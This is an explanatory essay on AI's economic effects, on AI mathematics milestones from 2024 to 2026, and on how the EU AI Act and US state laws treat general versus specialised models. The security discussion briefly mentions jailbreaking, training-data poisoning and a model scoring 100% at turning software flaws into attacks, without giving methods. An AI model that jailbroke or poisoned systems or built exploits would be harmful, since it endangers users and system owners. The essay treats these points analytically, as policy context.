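Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that he expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could give an account and a manager as it would a new employee. Firms that had not integrated weaker models could then adopt AI with little extra work. Economic effects could therefore arrive abruptly even if the models had improved smoothly. If this is right, it is hard to predict the size of later productivity gains from today's small ones.

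The argument is strongest where the obstacles are technical, and less convincing where they are legal or political or where the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. The 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, in The Gradient, gives the example of London Underground drivers, who earn almost twice the national median although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. A more capable model would not change that. AI can also create work for other people. A resident who opposes a new building could use it to produce a 1,000-page objection in minutes, which somebody would then have to answer. The essay's doubts about technical progress now look mistaken, but these points don't depend on them.

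The three positions imply different things for the next few years, and only Hanson predicts a bust. In that case, data-centre investment would fall sharply while GDP growth and the share of people in work still showed no clear effect of AI. The 2.25% productivity gain that American executives expect by the end of 2028 would count against Hanson's timetable if it came from using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view could be right even without a bust. It implies that the consequences of a mistake will determine where AI spreads, even when models perform equally well in tests. If they are right, firms will hand marketing copy and routine programming to AI long before diagnosis or legal judgments. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American healthcare businesses already used AI, slightly more than the average for all businesses, but counting adopters doesn't show whether they use it for paperwork or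 for decisions about patients. To test the prediction, researchers would have to find that out, as well as how much checking the businesses still do.

If AI can do the adapting itself, firms should need less time to put each new generation of models to work. Within a few years, productivity should grow faster in finance, software and professional services than in construction and hospitality, and firms that spent little on training or redesign should also gain. The 64% of adopters that have changed nothing are therefore worth following. If either of the other two views is right, these firms should still have gained little from AI by 2029, unless they have reorganised.

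## Mathematics from 2024 to 2026: general models overtake specialised ones

Specialised and general-purpose AI are easier to compare in mathematics, where both have attempted the same problems, than in national statistics, which can't easily separate their effects. In July 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. General-purpose language models reached gold a year later, and in the autumn of 2026 they solved problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

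### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

The Olympiad has six problems, each worth 7 points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants must write full proofs, so a lucky guess earns very few points.

DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. For example, a user proving that n² + n is even for every whole number n might first split the claim into two cases, one where n is even and one where n is odd. Lean then lists these as two smaller claims to prove, and the proof is finished when the list is empty.

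This makes proving a theorem a little like playing a board game. The position is the list of claims still to prove, a move is a proof step, and an empty list is a win. Hassabis describes AlphaProof as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, because it combined a language model with AlphaZero's search and trial-and-error learning. The language model suggested steps and estimated how hard the remaining claims were to prove, the search tried the suggestions, and Lean rejected invalid ones. Training on each completed proof made the model more likely to suggest similar steps. But unlike a Go player, who needs only one good move in each position, a system that splits a proof into two cases must prove both.

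AlphaZero could practise endlessly by playing itself, but AlphaProof needed theorems to practise on. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

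AlphaGeometry 2 was even narrower. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to add to a figure, and a second program used fixed rules to deduce the consequences.

Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

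### Two general-purpose models reach gold

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems. The model read the problems in ordinary language, had the same time limit as the contestants, used no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in English. Three former Olympiad medallists marked the proofs. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, attributed it to "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation when answering, and said OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the task. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, also scored 35, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers.

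The two companies described different amounts of preparation. Google said it had trained Deep Think on extra theorem-proving material, given it a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general advice about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company's model was not specific to the Olympiad. OpenAI didn't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell how many old contest problems it included. But even if both companies prepared heavily, their systems were language models that could also do other work.

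General-purpose training alone was not enough for gold. MathArena, which tests models on new contests, gave the same problems to publicly available models, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points. Aristotle, a specialised system from the start-up Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, solved five problems, as many as OpenAI's model and Deep Think. General-purpose models had therefore caught up with specialised ones in the contest, and they could do far more outside it. Hassabis says that AlphaGo, an earlier specialised system, inspired Deep Think's approach.

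### FrontierMath runs out of problems

Olympiad problems need only school mathematics. Epoch AI commissioned a harder test, FrontierMath, whose top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had scored 97.6% by September 2026.

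People wrote the problems but did not help the model solve them. A program marks each answer by comparing it with the correct one, often a large number, so a model can score without a valid proof. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells for office work, programming and much else. It has also contributed to new mathematics. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and GPT-6 Astra helped to reduce that figure to 186.

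### The Navier–Stokes equations

Famous unsolved problems became a more informative test once AI systems could solve nearly all of the hardest benchmark. One such problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer.

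OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that a breakdown is possible. Smithsonian Magazine describes the example as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The agents took 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent if all of them ran the whole time.

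People's contribution is harder to judge, because choosing the problem was itself valuable. In the statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, and had made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the proof after learning about their work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. But even by OpenAI's account, the rumours suggested that a century of computing might be worthwhile.

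GPT-6 Astra then translated the proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours. Two years earlier, people had to translate even the Olympiad questions into Lean for AlphaProof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without the outside force that OpenAI's proof used.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The method taught in schools needs about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n takes about 8 times as many operations. Mathematicians had found methods that lower the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the best possible exponent to be 2.

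DeepMind has worked on matrix multiplication with both specialised and general-purpose AI. AlphaTensor, a 2022 descendant of AlphaZero, only searched for ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve, which uses the general-purpose model Gemini to write and improve programs, found a way in 2025 to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than before. Treating a large matrix as a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, and doing the same within each block, gives an exponent of log 48 / log 4, or about 2.79. That is still far above the best known exponent, about 2.371, because a good method for small matrices need not be the best for huge ones.

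In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling n would then make the work about 4.8 times as large. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof has two parts. The first, published in October, shows that 9/4 is achievable, and human mathematicians have since re-proved and extended it. The second, released on 24 November, shows that no method can do better. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress certain networks repeatedly, until they are smaller than another theorem allows.

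OpenAI itself formalised the exponent in Lean for methods that only add, subtract and multiply. The paper also allows division, but the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division generally makes no difference to the exponent.

Humans mostly asked the questions. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its models about 4,000 research questions and now has a collection of 730 manuscripts in 375 series, mainly from an unreleased model. If each series came from one question, roughly one question in eleven led to a published result. About 42% of the main results have formal versions. The others are less reliable, and Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three unformalised papers in October because of a sign error.

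### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. It limits how irregularly prime numbers can occur. For example, it implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 and credited much of it to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then took the lead. An older proof of a related result relied on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, a property with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating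 this property with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and worked out how long the chain should be.

Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a comparison cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Riemann proof also seems to have needed its human expert, unlike other recent AI results. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the matrix result is.

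Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. Volunteers compiled the code and used two tools to confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as specialists had already stated it in Lean's shared library. Several proof checkers, some written independently in other programming languages, accepted the proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

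*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Formal checking lets people trust a proof that no one understands, which is one reason mathematics suits AI so well. Few employers could trust a business plan that no one understands, because it can't be formally checked.

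### What each milestone tells a forecaster

After AlphaProof's silver-medal score, forecasters could expect DeepMind to get better at formal mathematics, but they learned almost nothing about AI's ability to draft contracts, because AlphaProof's training had rewarded only Lean proofs. The same score from a general-purpose model is more informative, since whatever improved its long chains of reasoning may also help it with other work.

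The earlier calculation with 100 skills can be used to estimate how much more informative a general-purpose model's mathematical result is than a specialised one's. If improvements in two skills vary equally and have correlation r, an improvement in one predicts an improvement r times as large in the other. The correlation between mathematics and contract work is about zero for AlphaProof but could be anywhere from zero to one for a general-purpose model, so a forecaster needs evidence about r before drawing conclusions about the economy from a mathematical result.

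Even within mathematics, forecasters struggled to predict one milestone from another. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement. Results on FrontierMath and Navier–Stokes had shown that models were improving quickly, but forecasters couldn't tell from them how hard the Riemann hypothesis would be for AI.

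### Does training on mathematics improve other work?

Training a model on mathematics can improve its abilities in other fields, depending on the kind of training. In 2025 Maggie Huan, Xiang Yue and co-authors tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Rewarding it for correct answers also improved its performance in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it lose general abilities. Imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than rewards did, which may explain the loss.

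Zhoujun Cheng and co-authors found in the same year that the effect of reward training also depends on the subject. Training in other fields readily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which were already well covered in the models' earlier training data. It helped much less with logic puzzles, simulation and tables of data, where models needed training on those tasks.

These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. They make some transfer from mathematics plausible, since the leading developers rely heavily on reward training, but they give little reason to expect it everywhere. The leading developers also train on many subjects at once, so outsiders can't isolate what mathematics contributed to a model like GPT-6 Astra. A comparison of recent models can at least show whether mathematical ability and other abilities go together. OpenAI published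 these scores when it released GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 73.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 30.0% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 52.6% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 26.9% | 18.1% | 17.4% | 31.4% | 41.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 56.4% | 60.5% | 60.9% | 58.1% | 63.4% |
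| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 63.1 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 61.2 |

The mathematics scores are a poor guide to how these five models rank for most other purposes. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics and in three of the other four rows, but it comes fourth on the combined index. Claude Opus 5 is the weakest of the five at mathematics but beats GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 at scientific computing and professional tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same mathematics score as Claude Fable 5 but nearly twice its score on professional tasks.

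OpenAI also says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so at least some of the model's progress at office work probably came from training on that kind of work.

The gains within science are just as uneven. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of Tier 4 problems solved rose from 83% to 97.6%. The score on LifeSciBench, a biology test, rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%, and the score on OpenAI's own medicinal chemistry test rose from 47.4% to 49.3%. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how hard the test is as well as how hard the work it covers is. But the small improvements show that whatever helped Astra solve nearly all of Tier 4 did little for these two subjects.

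Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued the sudden side of the AlphaGo Zero debate, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to transfer widely. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that they will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Being easy to test does seem to help. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where success is easy to confirm. But it completed only 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which programs can also grade. Developers need many realistic practice tasks as well as a reliable test, and both are much easier to produce for mathematics than for running a company's computer systems or developing a drug.

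Kai Williams raises the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Earlier results give this some support, since AI agents were still failing nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects three months after the 2025 Olympiad. Mowshowitz gives a smaller example from forecasting. Shortly before the Riemann proof became public, someone asked Claude how likely such a proof was within about 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters were badly wrong too, but the example shows that a model can help prove a theorem without being able to judge how soon anyone will prove it.

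So r seems to be well above zero for programming and other technical work that developers can test, but its value for other work is much less certain. When a general-purpose model reaches a mathematical milestone, that is a good reason to look at its scores on other tasks, but the milestone is a poor substitute for those scores.

### Famous problems and the attention claim

The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs both made general news. Headlines included *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) and Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). Like the coverage of AlphaGo, these stories featured one hard problem and a clear result. But the system behind the Riemann proof was a general-purpose model, and the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof very probably was too. OpenAI hasn't released the Navier–Stokes system, so the public can't test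 how general it is.

The proofs are a different kind of counterexample to the attention claim than ChatGPT. ChatGPT drew attention because people could use it for many things, whereas the proofs drew attention as single achievements, something that, according to the claim, only problem-specific systems do. More accurately, the press likes a famous problem with a definite answer, whatever kind of system solves it. The problem's fame matters a great deal. Kai Williams thinks the stronger Navier–Stokes result of 20 November would have been huge news if the Riemann proof hadn't come out on the same day. In August, Scientific American even ran an article explaining that Claude had *not* proved the Riemann hypothesis, although it had made significant progress on a related problem (Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*).

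The proofs also complicate the rule that the public notices advances it can judge for itself. Almost nobody can judge a proof about fluid flow, but readers could understand that the problem had been open for decades, that it carried a $1 million prize and that the proof had passed a computer check. A trusted verdict can apparently draw public attention to a result that people cannot judge themselves.

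As in 2016, the headlines were a poor guide to economic importance. The matrix multiplication result, which sounds the most practical of the three, doesn't make existing chips faster, because it concerns the number of operations for extremely large matrices. Mathematicians' own work has changed more. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher. For AI use to spread this widely depended on models that mathematicians could use themselves, on whatever problem they were working on.

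## The European Union's AI Act as a test of the distinction

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bases legal duties on the distinction between problem-specific and general-purpose AI. A forecaster can treat breadth as a matter of degree, but a company has to know whether a rule applies to its model. The Act has two main sets of rules. One depends on what people use an AI system for, regardless of the kind of model that runs it. The other covers companies that offer general-purpose models, however their customers use them.

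### Rules for uses and rules for models

The rules on use ban a few practices and attach heavy duties to "high-risk" ones, such as deciding whom to hire or lend to. AI used as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, test its accuracy and make sure people can oversee it.

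The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) give a system's intended purpose an important role in its classification. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, includes some of the draft's examples from recruitment. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a manager has chosen can avoid being classified as high-risk, but one that chooses the qualifications cannot. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if employers rely mainly on its scores, while one that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording is not. All four tools could run on the same language model.

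The other set of rules applies to the model itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have extra duties even if the models are open-source. They must notify the Commission, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

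One product can fall under both sets of rules. If a recruitment company builds a candidate-ranking tool on Google's Gemini, Google has the duties for the model and the recruitment company has those for the tool.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. The law firm Cooley sets out the new timetable:

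| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk safety components in products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

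Providers of general-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission can now restrict access to the model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

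### Measuring generality in computing power

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other products. The definition mentions large-scale self-supervised training but doesn't require it. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

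This definition doesn't settle how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a test that companies can easily apply. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into pictures or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

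A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 1 billion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A model with 100 billion weights would reach that figure if it were trained on the same amount of text.

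The European Commission acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of breadth, and it allows exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but isn't general-purpose. A chess program trained with as much compute doesn't qualify either, because it produces no language or pictures. AlphaZero would therefore be problem-specific under the Act however long it trained. In less obvious cases, somebody still has to judge how many distinct tasks a model can do, because the amount of compute doesn't show this.

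The thresholds also go out of date. The Commission's draft put the general-purpose threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields, and the final version raised it to 10²³. The systemic-risk threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. It was still 10²⁵ FLOP after the July amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

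The law's systemic-risk category is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, so as the technology improves, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are well behind. A provider can try to avoid the rules by arguing that its model is one of these, but not by arguing that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because the Commission holds that someone must still control the underlying risks.

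### Testing one purpose and testing thousands

The usual way of checking problem-specific systems doesn't work well on general-purpose models. Suppose an auditor tests whether a specialised hiring tool treats women fairly by running 1,000 old applications through it, and the tool recommends 30% of the men and 21% of the women. Women succeed 0.7 times as often as men, so the auditor should investigate why. A second auditor would get the same result from the same applications, and the tool has no other uses to check.

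Suppose 50 employers use a chatbot to sort applications, each with its own instructions. One asks for people who would fit into a young team, while another removes the names and asks only about qualifications. An audit using one employer's instructions reveals little about how the chatbot sorts applications for the other 49, and nothing about the legal advice it gives other users.

Wang and colleagues list this difficulty of testing as one of four differences that matter for regulation. Another is that the uses of a general-purpose model have no risk in common. Specialised scoring tools share enough risks for one set of rules to cover them, but a general-purpose model can write children's stories with unsuitable content, legal documents that cite invented court cases, or computer code with security flaws. These risks hardly overlap. A rule that covers every use can refer only to what all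 the uses share, such as the model's size, which has little to do with any particular harm.

General-purpose models also raise legal questions that problem-specific ones rarely did. They can reproduce copyrighted text, generate false and defamatory claims about real people, imitate a voice for fraud, or help someone plan a biological weapon. Copyright law balances creators' rights against fair use, while biosecurity rules are meant to prevent a disaster before anyone knows how likely it is. Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI policy can serve both fields well.

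A general-purpose model often passes through several firms. One company trains it, another fine-tunes it, a third builds it into an app and a fourth uses the app. The developer of a tenant-scoring system knows that a mistake could leave somebody without a home, but the developer of a language model can't foresee most of its uses. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a company could have foreseen. They don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone, for instance. Courts can make the supplier of a faulty component pay, but fine-tuning alters the component itself, so working out whose changes caused the harm may take a long and expensive trial.

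### Should rules target uses or models?

Wang and colleagues conclude that rules should mostly target what people use AI for and what effects it has. Technical thresholds can miss harmful systems and catch harmless ones, since a misinformation bot may need little computing power and a climate model may need a lot. Companies can also design around a technical definition. EU law on genetically modified crops, for example, targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that produced similar crops and may be just as risky.

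Wang and colleagues would allow technical rules only as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think catastrophic risks could justify such rules, because a penalty after an engineered pandemic would come too late.

This exception is also the main reason to regulate the developers of the most capable models. A person who wants help with a biological weapon won't follow the rules for high-risk uses, and neither will someone who has stolen a model's weights. But the developer can test and secure the model before anyone else has it. Few companies can afford to build such models, so a regulator can keep track of them all.

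California and New York have taken this approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

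An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can judge this from the model alone, because the harm depends on who uses it and how. Their objection is convincing for unfair hiring but less so for biological weapons. Testers can find out before release whether a model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen, even if they can't tell whether anyone could follow them. SB 53 depends less on prediction, because it requires reports of what has gone wrong.

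A law can sometimes cover specialised and general systems with one rule. The EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images applies to apps built to make them, and to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent them. The European Parliament and Council describe the forbidden result in detail but let providers choose among methods such as filters and cleaner training data. This works because lawmakers already knew exactly what they wanted to stop, and a similar rule would be much harder to write for a harm that nobody has seen yet.

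### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues think the Act has its priorities backwards because it restricts some specialised systems more than general ones. They blame lobbying by the companies that build large models. They compare the result to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on a patient's eye.

Their case for specialisation rests partly on security. The leading way to keep a model from revealing personal data is to add random noise whenever training changes its weights. Every weight needs some noise, so privacy is harder to protect in a larger model. Attackers can also add malicious examples to the training data. Developers usually defend against this by removing unusual examples, but legitimate examples also look unusual when the data come from all over the web. A model that accepts long instructions also gives users more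 room for jailbreaking, which means getting it to break its safety rules.

Specialised software is also easier to test. Engineers build complex programs from modules that each do one thing. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint, does so little that experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. Nearly all modern software relies on it. Engineers can also give a module access only to what it needs. If a translation module has no access to the internet or the user's files, an attacker who takes control of it can spoil the translation but can't steal the files.

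These are good arguments for narrow permissions, but weaker ones for narrow models. A firm can offer a general-purpose model only as a translator and cut off its internet access. That product is specialised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' measure, which counts the services users can ask for. The model would keep the weaknesses that come with its size, but it could do less damage. Specialisation also doesn't guarantee that anyone can test a system thoroughly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that content recommendation and translation are extremely hard to specify, so no one can prove that a system does them correctly. A specialised recommender can also do a great deal of harm by promoting hate speech.

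The Act regulates uses of AI as well as models, which the comparison with eye surgery also overlooks. A general-purpose model that ranks job applicants falls under the same high-risk rules as a specialised tool, and its developer must also meet the duties for general-purpose models. Mayer Brown explains that, under the draft guidelines, a whole system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. For now the timetable favours specialised systems, because the duties for general-purpose models already apply and those for hiring tools don't start until December 2027.

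The objection still has some force. A chatbot company can exclude hiring in its instructions for use, but an employer may use the chatbot for hiring anyway. Under the Act, changing the system's purpose in this way can make the employer its legal provider. The employer would then have to test and document a system it didn't build, while the company that knows the model best would have only the general duties. The Act does require model developers to give technical information to firms that build on their models, but an employer with a chatbot subscription may have nobody who can use that information.

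### Two borderline models

Suppose a start-up takes an open-source general-purpose model that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses another 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune it for ranking job applicants. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the start-up becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes take more than a third of the original computing power. Here the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times what the start-up used, so it has no duties as a model provider. But its ranking tool is high-risk, so from December 2027 the start-up will have all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

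Much heavier fine-tuning would make the case less clear. If the start-up used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would pass the one-third mark but might end up with a model that can only rank applicants. Wang and colleagues would still call the model general-purpose because of how its training began. It probably isn't under the Commission's guidelines, which exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The start-up would need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data only if the model counted as general-purpose. The classification would make little difference to job applicants, because the ranking tool is high-risk either way.

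The label matters much more for a large model trained only on biological data. A model that learned by predicting hidden parts of DNA and protein sequences, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be self-supervised and well above the 10²³ threshold. But it couldn't write, speak or produce pictures, so it probably wouldn't count as general-purpose under the numerical test. DNA probably isn't text for this purpose, even though biologists write it as a string of letters. The guidelines treat language specially because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

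The model could still qualify as an exception if it does a wide range of distinct tasks, such as predicting which mutations cause disease, designing enzymes and suggesting changes to a virus. Bengio and colleagues would probably call it general-purpose, since they give that label to AlphaFold 3. But the Commission's closest example is a weather model, which doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only simulate weather or other physical systems. A company with a biological model could reasonably argue that biology is just as narrow.

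If that argument succeeds, the systemic-risk rules can't apply to the model, however capable it becomes, because they cover only general-purpose models. The rules on use may not apply either. The Act doesn't list designing proteins or viruses as a high-risk use, and it exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. SB 53 has a similar gap, since it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output. A model that could help somebody design a dangerous virus might therefore escape rules that apply to an ordinary chatbot.

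Wang and colleagues also recommend tracing every step from a harmful idea to the harm itself, and strengthening the barriers that AI leaves in place. Someone with a design for a virus still needs biological materials and a laboratory. Governments can license researchers who handle dangerous agents, enforce laboratory security and require suppliers to screen orders. These checks apply whether the design came from a biological model, a chatbot or a person, though AI could weaken them by finding a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls.
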